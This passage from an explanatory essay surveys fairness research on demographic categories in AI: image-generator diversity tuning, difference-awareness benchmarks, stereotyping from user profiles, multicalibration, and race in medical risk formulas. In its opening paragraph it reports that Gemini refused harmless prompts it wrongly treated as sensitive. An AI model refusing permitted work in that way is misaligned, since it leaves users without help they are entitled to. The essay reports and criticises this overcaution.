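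Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for "cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

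Google's list of groups and its aim were reasonable, but it had no rule for when the groups were relevant. Adding more ethnicities to the list would have made the soldiers in the generated images more varied but no more accurate.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built a test for both kinds of error. It has 60 prompts, of which 20 leave race and gender open ("farmer"), 20 imply a gender ("pope") and 20 imply a race ("samurai"). The measures are

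$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels shown}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels possible}}.$$

If a model draws both male and female popes, its precision for gender is one half, because only one of the two genders it shows is correct. If it draws only male farmers, its precision is perfect but its recall is one half, because it leaves out women, who can also be farmers.

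By mid-2025, most of the nine models tested rarely inserted a wrong race or gender, though Adobe's Firefly was the main exception. The more common fault was now too little variety when the prompt left race or gender open. The best remedy was to have a language model identify which characteristics a prompt leaves open and rewrite the prompt accordingly.

That remedy depends on someone judging correctly which characteristics a role implies. Friedrich and colleagues checked their judgements against Wikipedia and Wikidata, but they still assigned a race to the prompts "olympic medal winner" and "Roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria. They sort the faces into African, East Asian, Indian and Western, so Leila has no obvious category here either.

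A developer can also overcorrect and teach a model that group membership never matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of Claude stating that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by ignoring group differences.

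They therefore wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction. A synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for some posts, for instance, although employers in general may not choose by religion. *Difference awareness* is the share of these questions on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* checks that it does not draw distinctions everywhere. If $A$ is the number of correct distinctions and $W$ the number of times the model favours one group when it should treat both alike, it is

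$$\frac{A}{A+W}.$$

Some standard methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognising real differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with ten models, asked each model to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness score in 28 of 40 comparisons. That score rewards a model for drawing distinctions and does not penalise unnecessary ones, so it should be read alongside contextual awareness. Correcting a model's judgement of relevance did not always improve its final answer.

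Some of the answers counted as correct are political. One set of questions asks whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans into particular occupations. In the answer key, the correct answer is yes where they are underrepresented, but many Americans would disagree. Wang, Phan and colleagues are open about this and keep such questions separate from factual ones, so a developer with other values can leave them out.

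### When a profile replaces the person

A *demographic profile* is a short list of the groups a user belongs to, which a developer gives to a model so that it adapts its answers. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such profiles help a model understand individuals or only imitate their groups.

The study randomly sampled 1,000 people from the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey and used 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the person. In the second, it received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation of up to five turns in which the same facts came up while the person asked for advice about a career or investments.

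Alignment is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. The *homogenization rate* is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers are. Let $h_u$ be person $u$'s answers, $m_u$ the model's answers for that person, and $c_g$ the centre of the person's group $g$, meaning the group's median answer to each question. Then

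$$H=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert m_u-c_g\rVert<\lVert h_u-c_g\rVert\big],$$

where $U$ is the set of people, the double bars measure distance, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The team calculated the rate for groups defined by each of the six attributes and took the average. As a baseline, they replaced the model with another person from the same group. That gives about 50%, since either of two randomly chosen people is equally likely to be nearer the centre.

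The alignment figures for conversations in this table are averages of the career and investment results.

| Model | Alignment: no information | Alignment: profile | Alignment: conversation | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
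| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles improved alignment in five of the seven models. In the same five, the homogenization rate was above the human baseline. For all six attributes, it was also significantly higher than when the team shuffled the group labels at random. With GPT-5.1, the model's answers for four in five people were closer to the group's centre than those people's own answers were. The larger Llama and Qwen models homogenized more than the smaller ones. Conversations lowered the homogenization rate in every model.

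Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with stereotypes. They advise developers to give a model the history of its conversations with a user instead of a list of labels.

### How much of this is the profile's fault?

It is worth asking what a perfect guesser would do with the same profile. Suppose it knows only that a person belongs to group $g$ and has to guess the answer $y$ to a question. If its guess is $a$, its expected squared error is

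$$E\big[(y-a)^2\mid g\big]=\text{Var}(y\mid g)+\big(E[y\mid g]-a\big)^2.$$

The guess does not affect the first term, which is the variation within the group. The second term is zero only if the guess equals the group's average. So the guesser does best by giving everyone in the group the average answer.

Suppose half of a group answers 2 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 8. Guessing 5 for everyone is always off by 3, so the squared error is always 9. Guessing 2 or 8 at random is exactly right half of the time and off by 6 the rest of the time, so the squared error averages 18. Random guessing preserves the group's variety and would produce a homogenization rate of about 50%, but it doubles the squared error. Always guessing 5 would produce a rate near 100%, because 5 is the centre of the group and almost everyone's own answer is further from it.

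Zhong and colleagues use correlations and medians, so the calculation does not apply exactly, but we should still expect a high homogenization rate from a good guesser who has only a profile. If two people have the same profile, no improvement to the model could let it determine which of them answered 2. The instructions also required the model to choose an option, so it couldn't reply that the profile contained too little information.

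Zhong and colleagues reject the idea that the models homogenize people simply for the sake of accuracy, because Qwen2.5 7B homogenized 69.4% of people even though profiles made its answers less accurate. But a model could produce the same result by estimating the average badly. A model that avoids extreme answers will also be nearer the centre than many people are, whether or not its answers depend on their groups. The shuffling test supports this reading, because the real labels made a significant difference for Qwen2.5 7B on only three of the six attributes.

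Exaggeration is a better sign of a fault in the models. A perfect guesser would reproduce the average differences between groups at their true size. The researchers compared the distance between groups in the models' answers with the distance in the human answers. It was larger in five models, including QwQ 32B (a ratio of 1.77), Qwen2.5 72B (1.46) and DeepSeek-V3 (1.40). These models made old and young people, or rich and poor people, seem more different than they are. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates, but its ratio was 0.95, so it did not exaggerate group differences on this measure.

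The choice of categories matters here too. One of the six attributes is continent, so Swedes and Bulgarians share a European centre, even though Wightman and colleagues found a gap between them. A finer profile would leave less variation within each group and should make the average a better guess, but people who share a country and a social background still differ.

The evidence for conversations is weaker than it first looks, because four of the seven models matched people less well with a conversation than with no information about them. GPT-5.1's alignment was 0.557 with a conversation and 0.584 without information. Its answers had moved away from the group's centre but not closer to the person. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest homogenization rate, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to its largely ignoring the profile.

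These conversations could not reveal much about individuals because another model, GPT-5, had invented the user's side of them from the profile. Any personal details it added were not facts about the survey respondent, so they could not help to predict that person's answers. The researchers also used 80 real conversations, and three of the four models they tested gave answers significantly further from the group centres than when they were given a profile, so the effect is not limited to invented dialogue. But the researchers measured only the distance from the centre, so we still do not know whether the answers fitted the real users any better.

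The amount of conversation needed to reduce homogenization also varied by model. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was still 80.5% after three turns and fell to 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell gradually, and Qwen2.5 72B's hardly fell. In another trial, the team gave GPT-5.1 a profile and statements based on the person's real survey answers, for example that the user strongly values family. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suspect that the statements worked as extra group labels, but this was one small trial with one model.

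If a company gives its model a user's demographic profile, the answers will tend to suit the typical member of the user's group, so the company should not present them as the user's own views. Where a user's values matter, asking about them is likely to work better than inferring them from age and occupation.

### Sliding between religion, ethnicity and nationality

A label can also lead a model to the wrong group. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* provides some evidence of this. It asked models to describe who would accept or reject a biased text, using up to ten characteristics, including religion, race, ethnicity and nationality. The texts gave no information about any reader, so the right answer was "Unknown", but most models described someone anyway.

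When the text attacked Arabs, GPT-5.1's most common description of a person who would reject it was "Muslim", ahead of "Arab". Many Arabs are Christians, and most Muslims are not Arabs. When the text attacked Jews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added "Judaism" and sometimes "Israeli", although most Jews do not live in Israel and many Israelis are not Jewish. Llama 3.3 70B's five most common descriptions of someone who would reject an attack on Jews included "Muslim" and "Palestinian". The model apparently treated an attack on a religious or ethnic group as part of a conflict between nations.

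Some of this may come from the form the models had to fill in. A model that imagines someone who is both Arab and Muslim will enter something under both ethnicity and religion, which does not mean it confuses the two. The form does less to explain why "Muslim" came up more often than "Arab" for texts about Arabs, though a few of those texts may also have mentioned Islam. The researchers acknowledge that their list of characteristics may have influenced the scores.

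Their scoring had to make the same distinctions. For texts about Arabs, they counted "Arab" and "Middle Eastern" as naming the targeted group, but not "Muslim". For texts about Jews, they counted "Jewish", but not "Judaism" or "Israeli". By this count, the models named the targeted group as people who would *accept* the text in 44% of descriptions for Muslims, 39% for Jews and 13% for Arabs. The low figure for Arabs is hard to compare with the others because it excludes answers of "Muslim".

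Models could have learned these slides from their training data, since people make them too. A classifier trained on the conflicting labels for hostility to Arabs that Majumdar and colleagues had to reconcile would get contradictory information about the same people. A filter that treats "Israeli" and "Jewish" as the same could mistake criticism of the Israeli government for hatred of Jews and remove it, or mistake hatred of Jews for criticism of the government and let it through.

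The stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected contain a less obvious example. They expected models to produce fewer harmful associations about Christians in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian, but found more in the seven such languages than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Their explanation is that when a model writes in English about a "Christian", the character tends to be a working-class immigrant from Latin America rather than a typical American, and the harmful associations are really about such immigrants.

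They could not confirm this, because their method records which attributes occur together and not which one is responsible. If they are right, a developer who responded to the figures by training a model to be more respectful of Christianity would not reduce the prejudice against Latin American immigrants.

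## Could fairness and alignment work do without named categories?

Every scheme so far has left somebody out, so one alternative is to stop naming groups altogether. An unfair decision harms a person whatever category they are in. Miriam, who had no box to tick for being Jewish, could still object if a lender gave better terms to people whose finances were just like hers. If testers could check for that directly, they would need no list of groups, no membership rule and no record of anyone's religion. They also could not overlook a group by forgetting to list it.

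There are also practical reasons to do without named categories. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point out that demographic data are often missing. American lenders generally have to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, religion or sex, and only 14% of teenage users share a complete profile with Meta. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report that many of Meta's engineers struggle to say which groups they should protect.

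### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed *individual fairness*, the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities that a system gives person $x$ of each possible outcome. Let $D$ measure how far apart two people's probabilities are, and let $d(x,y)$ measure how different the two people are for the task at hand. The system is fair if

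$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)\quad\text{for every pair of people } x,y.$$

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes two college applicants who went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant to admission, the distance between them might be 0.01. We can then tell, without defining "the poor", that a system that gives the richer applicant a 90% chance and the poorer one a 70% chance is unfair, because the difference in treatment is 0.2, much larger than the distance between them.

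The rule also forbids a trick that would pass many group tests. A college can equalise admission rates between groups by vetting majority applicants carefully and picking minority applicants at random, which gives the strongest minority applicants no better chance than the weakest.

This approach depends heavily on the measure $d$, and there is no general method for choosing it. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) notes that a young, obese person and an old, fit one differ in obvious ways but may have a similar risk of stroke. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

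The choice of measure can bring the categories back. Fleisher compares a white applicant who scored 1400 on the SAT, an American admissions test, with a Black applicant who scored 1250. If $d$ counts only points, the two are far apart, and the college may treat them differently. If $d$ allows for possible bias in the test and unequal access to coaching, they are close together, and the college must treat them alike. Computing the second measure requires knowing each applicant's race. The first can be computed without it, but anyone who uses it is assuming that a point means the same for everyone.

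Race can also enter the measure to an applicant's disadvantage. Fleisher imagines a university where Black students do worse because of racism on campus and in the job market. A similarity measure based on applicants' likelihood of success would then treat Black and white applicants with the same scores as very different. Fleisher argues that the idea of similarity alone doesn't distinguish this use of race from the other one. Someone must first decide which differences are fair to count.

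Dwork and colleagues intended to take group membership into account. In one of their examples, a minority steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that ignores group membership and recruits from finance will hire the minority's less talented students.

Treating similar people alike can still produce very unequal results. Suppose a lender shows its better loan only to people with high credit scores. If 90% of a minority group has low scores, compared with 10% of everyone else, most of the minority will see the worse offer, while most other people will see the better one. Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the distances between people so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other, which requires knowing who belongs to each group.

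Some researchers hope to learn $d$ from human judgements instead of writing it down. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) tries to infer it from answers to comparison questions, but calls the problem notoriously hard. Fleisher adds that asking more judges removes random mistakes but not a prejudice the judges share.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not guarantee fairness, since a college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants alike. Individual fairness seems most useful for consistently applying a judgement about who is similar, but it cannot supply that judgement.

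### Every group that a rule can pick out

Other methods still use groups but have an algorithm search for the ones that matter. These methods can't protect every conceivable group because, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) explain in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, any imperfect system is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. So they consider only groups that a relatively simple rule can pick out.

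One such rule is "Black and female". Checking that group exposes the system described earlier, which selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. In an experiment on real data, Kearns and colleagues used 18 attributes and searched all the groups that could be defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of them. The search can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but standard learning methods worked well enough in this experiment. However, the rules combine only attributes marked as protected. If religion is not one of them, the search cannot directly target Harpreet's group.

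Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, allow the rules to use any recorded feature. Their requirement, *multicalibration*, is that a score can be taken at face value inside every group in a large collection $\mathcal{C}$. If $f(i)$ is the system's score for person $i$ and $p_i$ is the person's true probability of the outcome, then for every group $G$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every score $v$,

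$$\big|\,E[p_i\mid i\in G,\ f(i)=v]-v\,\big|\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. (The full definition makes exceptions for very small sets of people.)

Their main example is a lender that makes no effort to learn about a poor community. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 members have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the other 800 have a 20% chance, so the average is 34%. If the lender gives everyone a score of 0.34, the scores are perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, and the lender can turn everyone away. Now suppose the data show that the 200 are the members who have always paid their rent on time. "Members who pay their rent on time" is then a group in $\mathcal{C}$, so multicalibration requires the lender to raise their scores to about 0.9. If nothing in the data separates the 200 from the 800, multicalibration doesn't help them.

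Meta now uses a version of this on hundreds of models. Its engineers supply a list of features, such as age and country, but don't define any groups. The method trains small decision trees to find where the existing model's scores are too high or too low, corrects those scores, and repeats the process. It stops when the predictions no longer improve on data held back from training. In live tests, it beat the company's previous correction method on 24 of 27 models.

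Tax and colleagues also tested whether the method protects groups it is not given. On 11 public datasets, it reduced the calibration error for a short list of named groups by 54% on average, compared with 51% for a rival method that was given the list. However, the datasets contained features such as race, sex and age, and the method could use them. The result therefore shows that engineers may not need to name the groups, but not that they can do without data on these features.

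When a dataset lacks race, researchers can try to predict it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) did this for Californian workers. Sex and age were on record, so the predictor identified women and older people perfectly, but it made some mistakes about multiracial people and white women. These mistakes were small enough to put a useful upper limit on how unfair the model being assessed could be to the true groups. Training or checking the predictor still requires knowing some people's race.

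Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set aside bias in the data itself, which seriously limits their approach. The American hospital tool described at the start could have predicted costs accurately for every group in $\mathcal{C}$ and still passed over sick Black patients.

### Protecting the worst-off without knowing who they are

It is possible to go further and ignore people's features when defining the groups. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) trains a model to do as well as it can for whichever sizeable part of the population it serves worst. In a simplified form, the aim is

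$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{G:\,P(G)\ge\alpha}\ E[\text{error}_\theta\mid G],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's settings and $G$ can be any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population.

Two hypothetical speech recognisers are tested on 100 people. The first gets 5% of words wrong for 90 of them and 40% for the other ten, averaging 8.5%. The second gets 9% wrong for the 90 and 15% for the ten, averaging 9.6%. Ordinary training selects the first because its average error is lower. If $\alpha$ is 10%, worst-case training selects the second, without anyone needing to know that the ten people share an accent.

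But some of the ten may just have bad microphones, and then the model gives up accuracy for everyone else to fit noise. The 2018 paper acknowledges that noisy or malicious data can look just like a minority, and that the groups its method protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination. Wang, Yin and colleagues raise a similar worry about classifiers, where the "worst-off" may be mainly the cases the model happened to misclassify. Also, a group that a system treats moderately badly for years might never be among the worst tenth.

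### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Researchers can also let an algorithm form groups and then examine what the members of each group have in common. This avoids a weakness of multicalibration: *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that it can overlook groups outside the chosen collection. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues made a thorough attempt in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then used a second model, which other developers had trained on ordinary pictures and captions, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering algorithm, which received no information about the patients' race, sex or age, grouped images with similar numbers and similar scores from the heart model.

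The algorithm sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups. The researchers compared them with 17 groups from the hospital's records, which covered sex, age, race, body weight, patient position and other medical findings.

| Measure | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Share of enlarged hearts that the model found | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
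| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |

The gaps between the discovered groups look much larger because of a single group, the one with an accuracy of 0.61. Its main feature is that the model had given its images high scores. The model classified 98% of the group's enlarged hearts as enlarged, but also 98% of its normal ones. An algorithm that sorts images partly by the model's own answers is likely to produce a group like this. Without this group, the accuracy of the discovered groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, a gap of 16 points, compared with 14 for the recorded groups. The same group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

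The other measures still give reason to look. In one group, which contained unusually many men and people with a high body weight, the model found only about one in ten enlarged hearts. A hospital that compared men with women would have missed this, because the model found 48% of men's enlarged hearts and 46% of women's.

Researchers can often tell what the members of these groups have in common, but it is seldom a social category. Bissoto and colleagues compared each group with the records and found the strongest links with the angle of the X-ray, tubes and other devices in the picture, and the model's own scores. Pacific Islander was the only ethnicity with a significant link to any group. That group also contained many pacemakers, and retraining the model to do better on it raised balanced accuracy for patients with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%.

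Some groups remained unexplained. Two groups both had many support devices and otherwise similar profiles, but the share of enlarged hearts that the model found differed between them by 24 percentage points. The groups also changed when the researchers described the images with a medical model instead of the general one. Lung diseases and old age then marked some groups, and body weight no longer did. So the groups depend partly on which model describes the images, as they do on the choice of axes in an ordinary scheme.

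A patient could not recognise herself as a member of the group labelled A6, which had no strong link to anything on record. She could not find the other members, and no organisation campaigns for them. She would probably also struggle to frame a complaint of discrimination, since the law protects the characteristics it lists. She would have a stronger case if someone could show that the group was mostly women or old people, but this would mean translating it into a recorded category.

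A hospital can act on a discovered group without translating it into a named category. The researchers suggest sending X-rays from a badly served group to a specialist, even if nobody can explain the group, and they connect this to the European Union's rules on human oversight and monitoring of medical AI. Discovered groups therefore seem better suited to safety checks than to claims of injustice.

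In theory, too, methods that learn their own groups still depend partly on the recorded ones. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves that its method performs nearly as well as one that divides people by a recorded attribute, but the guarantee weakens as the learned groups diverge from the recorded ones.

### Asking people instead of labelling them

Value alignment can avoid groups by predicting a person's values from other things they have said. Labels have clear limits as predictors. In the European survey that Wightman and colleagues used, country and 15 social variables together explained less than half of the variation in people's closeness to each model.

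A simple calculation shows how few answers it might take to do better than a label. Suppose that any two of a set of related questions have the same correlation $\rho$ across people. The average of $k$ earlier answers then explains a share

$$\frac{k\rho^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

of the variation in a new answer. Let a demographic label explain 10%. If $\rho$ is 0.3, one earlier answer explains 9%, two explain 14% and five explain 20%. But the share can never exceed $\rho$. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, no number of answers will beat the label. A user's views on divorce will probably say a lot about her views on marriage, and much less about her views on taxes.

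This assumes that the model uses the answers as well as possible, which it may not. In the small trial described earlier, adding a person's real survey answers to a profile only moved GPT-5.1's predictions closer to the group's centre, and replacing the profile with conversation history did not clearly move the predictions closer to the person.

A model of individual values also has no basis for predicting the values of a new user who has said nothing. Its developer has to choose a default, which will suit some people better than others. The model's predictions would not be equally accurate for everyone either. If they were less accurate for people who left school early, perhaps because graduates had written the questions, a tester would have to sort users by education to find out.

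### Race in the formula and race in the check

A system can use a category to make decisions, and a tester can use it to check how those decisions turned out. People who want to get rid of racial categories often confuse these two uses. The distinction matters in American medicine, for example, where doctors are now removing race from many of the formulas that estimate a patient's risk of disease.

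In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen argues for removing race from medical risk calculators. The older heart disease calculator required doctors to enter a patient's race as "Black, White, or other", so they had to ask or guess. In March 2026, new American guidelines replaced it with equations called PREVENT, which leave out race and include kidney health, diabetes and the patient's postal code. Kidney medicine had already made a similar change. The old formula for kidney function was based on the assumption that Black people have more muscle, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed specialist care and transplants.

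The kidney case is strong evidence that a racial category in a formula can do harm, but the heart case is weaker evidence. Nolen writes that the science became more accurate once race was removed, but PREVENT also draws on newer data from 6 million patients and considers more risk factors, so removing race may not explain the improvement. PREVENT's use of postal codes may also bring back some information about race, given how segregated American housing is.

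Removing race from an algorithm can also do harm. In *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, Madhusoodanan reports that Anna Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults, about two-thirds of them Black, to build two colorectal cancer risk calculators, one with race and one without. Black participants developed the cancer more often but were less likely to report a family history of it, probably because their family records were less complete. The calculator without race therefore flagged fewer of them as high-risk and would have sent fewer for screening.

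How much this matters depends on what doctors do with the score. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, took established formulas for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that include race, and made a race-free version of each. For a patient with other characteristics $x$, the race-free risk is the average over racial groups,

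$$r(x)=\sum_g P(g\mid x)\,r(x,g),$$

where each group's weight is its share of people with those characteristics. The race-free versions underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet between 95% and 98% of people would have received the same recommendation either way.

The few patients whose recommendation changed had little to gain or lose. Doctors recommend a treatment when a patient's risk of illness $r$ exceeds a threshold $t$, where the treatment's benefits equal its drawbacks. If treating someone who would otherwise fall ill is worth 1 unit, the expected gain from treatment is $r-t$. For statins, which lower cholesterol, $t$ is 7.5%. A Black patient with a true risk of 8% and a race-free estimate of 7% would go untreated, but the expected loss is only 0.005 units.

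Including race in risk estimates can help patients more when treatment is scarce. Suppose there are only enough statins for people whose risk is above 12%. A patient with a true risk of 13% and an estimate of 11% now loses 0.055 units, eleven times as much. Coots and colleagues calculated that, in this scenario, including race would gain Black patients about 80 units per 10,000 people. When there was enough treatment for everyone above the normal threshold, no racial group gained more than 17 for any of the three diseases.

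These figures are valid only if the formulas with race are accurate, which is part of what Nolen disputes. A race-free formula built from scratch might also do better than an average of race-based ones. But the researchers could tell whom the race-free versions misjudged only because they had each person's race on record.

The same is true of Zink's explanation for the missed cancer cases. Zink says that adjusting for race might be unnecessary where family histories are reliable, but a hospital has to know which patients are Black to learn whether its histories are as reliable for them as for white patients.

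## Should the categories be written down, and who should decide them?

A hospital that wants to know whether its cancer calculator misses cancer in Black patients needs a record of which patients are Black. To make that record, it needs a list of races and a rule for deciding who belongs to each.

1. A test for group fairness needs a set of groups.
2. Someone chooses the set.
3. The result can depend on the choice.
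4. People cannot challenge a choice that they cannot see.
5. The people a test should protect ought to be able to challenge the choices behind its result.

So anyone who runs such a test should publish an explicit ontology, with its groups, definitions, membership rules and relations.

Without the fifth premise, which is easy to leave out, the others only describe how tests work and give nobody a reason to publish anything. Most of the serious objections are to it, though each of the others has opponents too.

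People who prefer methods without named groups can accept the first premise and run a different kind of test. The American government's case for dropping race from the census is more radical. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) calls race one of several "immaterial personal characteristics". The bureau means that race is irrelevant to counting each state's residents, which it considers the only constitutional purpose of the census. Even if the bureau is right, race can still matter to whether a cancer calculator works. But an official who wants no group tests at all can accept all five premises without publishing anything.

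The tester has to decide whether to classify people by birth certificate, passport or their own answer, and whether to merge small groups. Someone who thinks that races or sexes exist in nature may reject the second premise on the grounds that the tester finds the groups rather than choosing them, but the tester would still have to make these decisions.

Mickel provides some evidence for the third premise. Using the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida, Mickel trained the same simple model six times to predict reoffending, each time on a different selection of racial groups. The selections varied as they might if researchers had agreed to use "white and non-white" or "Black and non-Black" but disagreed about whom to include. None of the models received race as an input. A false alarm here means that the model flagged someone who did not reoffend.

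| Groups in the training data | Overall accuracy | False alarms, Black defendants | False alarms, Hispanic defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.8% | 39.7% | 22.8% |
| White, Black | 67.9% | 41.0% | 22.8% |
| White, Hispanic, "Other" | 68.0% | 35.1% | 15.8% |
| White, Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 15.8% |
| Black, Hispanic, "Other" | 67.4% | 41.3% | 21.1% |
| Black, Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 21.1% |

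The overall accuracy barely changes, while the false alarm rate for Black defendants varies by almost seven points. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the category scheme, because leaving people out also changes the training data, and few researchers would define "non-white" in a way that excludes Black people. Still, it shows that readers need to know more about a dataset than that its categories were "white and non-white".

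The fourth premise is too strong. A hidden choice is much harder to challenge, but not impossible. ProPublica challenged COMPAS with records from a sheriff's office and did not need the developer's permission or its list of groups. Outsiders can sometimes test a system with their own categories, but they cannot get the data for most commercial systems.

### Does a written list harden the groups?

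The first objection to publishing the categories is reification, which means treating a social category as a natural fact. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that collecting more demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to help. If a study compares illness between races but records nothing about housing, work or discrimination, readers may conclude that race itself causes the difference. Andrus and Villeneuve say this has happened many times in medical research. One example is the assumption about Black people's muscles in the old kidney formula.

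Categories can also change the people in them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the "looping effect". Someone who learns which habits make others see her as "queer" may start to interpret her own behaviour that way, and then adjust it. Andrus and Villeneuve think the risk is lower when a company uses the data only to check for unequal outcomes, and higher on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which could use the data to choose what people see.

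The obvious reply is that an unstated scheme reifies groups at least as much as a stated one. Without an explanation, a column headed "race" looks like a physical measurement, such as height. Readers are unlikely to mistake it for a biological fact if a note explains that a police officer chose among six options in 2013.

In practice, though, researchers copy lists without the notes. The American standard describes its groups as socio-political, but researchers still use them as if they needed no explanation. A well-documented list may even spread faster, because it looks authoritative and saves other people work. So publishing a scheme can make it harder to change, and the harm is greater if the scheme has no stated purpose. Whoever publishes a list of five castes for testing a matchmaking service should state that purpose in the list, and someone should be required to review it after a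 few years.

A record of someone's identity can also become outdated. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that many people's gender or sexuality changes over time, and that multiracial people may present themselves differently in different settings. They recommend letting people update their answers when a company keeps the data for a long time. This takes little effort and fixes outdated records, but it doesn't help people who can't find a suitable option on the list.

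### A list of groups and a list of people

The second objection is that explicit categories make it easier to watch minorities. Andrus and Villeneuve give several reasons to take this seriously. A government can use records of immigration status to detain and deport people. US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, so data about some people exposed others who had shared nothing. Users of Grindr, a dating app for gay men, became much less willing to state their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

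These objections apply to recording who belongs to a group, not to publishing the list of groups. Harpreet loses no privacy when a developer publishes a scheme with "Sikh" in it, but he may lose some when a company stores the fact that he is Sikh. A company with a secret scheme has to store the same information, and he has no way to object. Facebook's users could not correct their "ethnic affinity" while they didn't know the company was guessing it.

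But a developer who has promised to test how its system treats Sikhs will want to know which users are Sikhs. Several techniques can limit the harm from collecting this information. To achieve *k-anonymity*, the data holder merges details until at least $k$ people share each combination that appears in the data. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that a published result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. *Secure multiparty computation* keeps the data encrypted during the calculation, and the company learns only the totals.

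The first two methods work worst for small groups. In the sample of diabetes patients described earlier, only six were Hispanic women aged 80 or over. With $k=10$, they would be merged into a larger group. Noise that adds or removes two cases hardly matters in a group of 1,000, but in a group of six it could hide a serious problem or make one appear where there is none. Andrus and Villeneuve add that none of the methods gives people any say over how a company classifies them.

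### Asking, labelling and guessing

A developer can find out who belongs to a group in three ways, which Andrus and Villeneuve compare.

| Method | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Usually the most accurate; people know that the data exist | Many decline, and asking can look suspicious |
| Have someone label them | Fewer gaps; useful if discrimination depends on appearance | Expensive; some traits, such as sexuality, are not visible in a photograph |
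| Guess statistically | Cheap, even for millions of people | Often the least accurate; people may never find out |

Companies often guess people's race, partly because of the law. In many fields, the law forbids them to ask but allows them to use a guess to look for discrimination.

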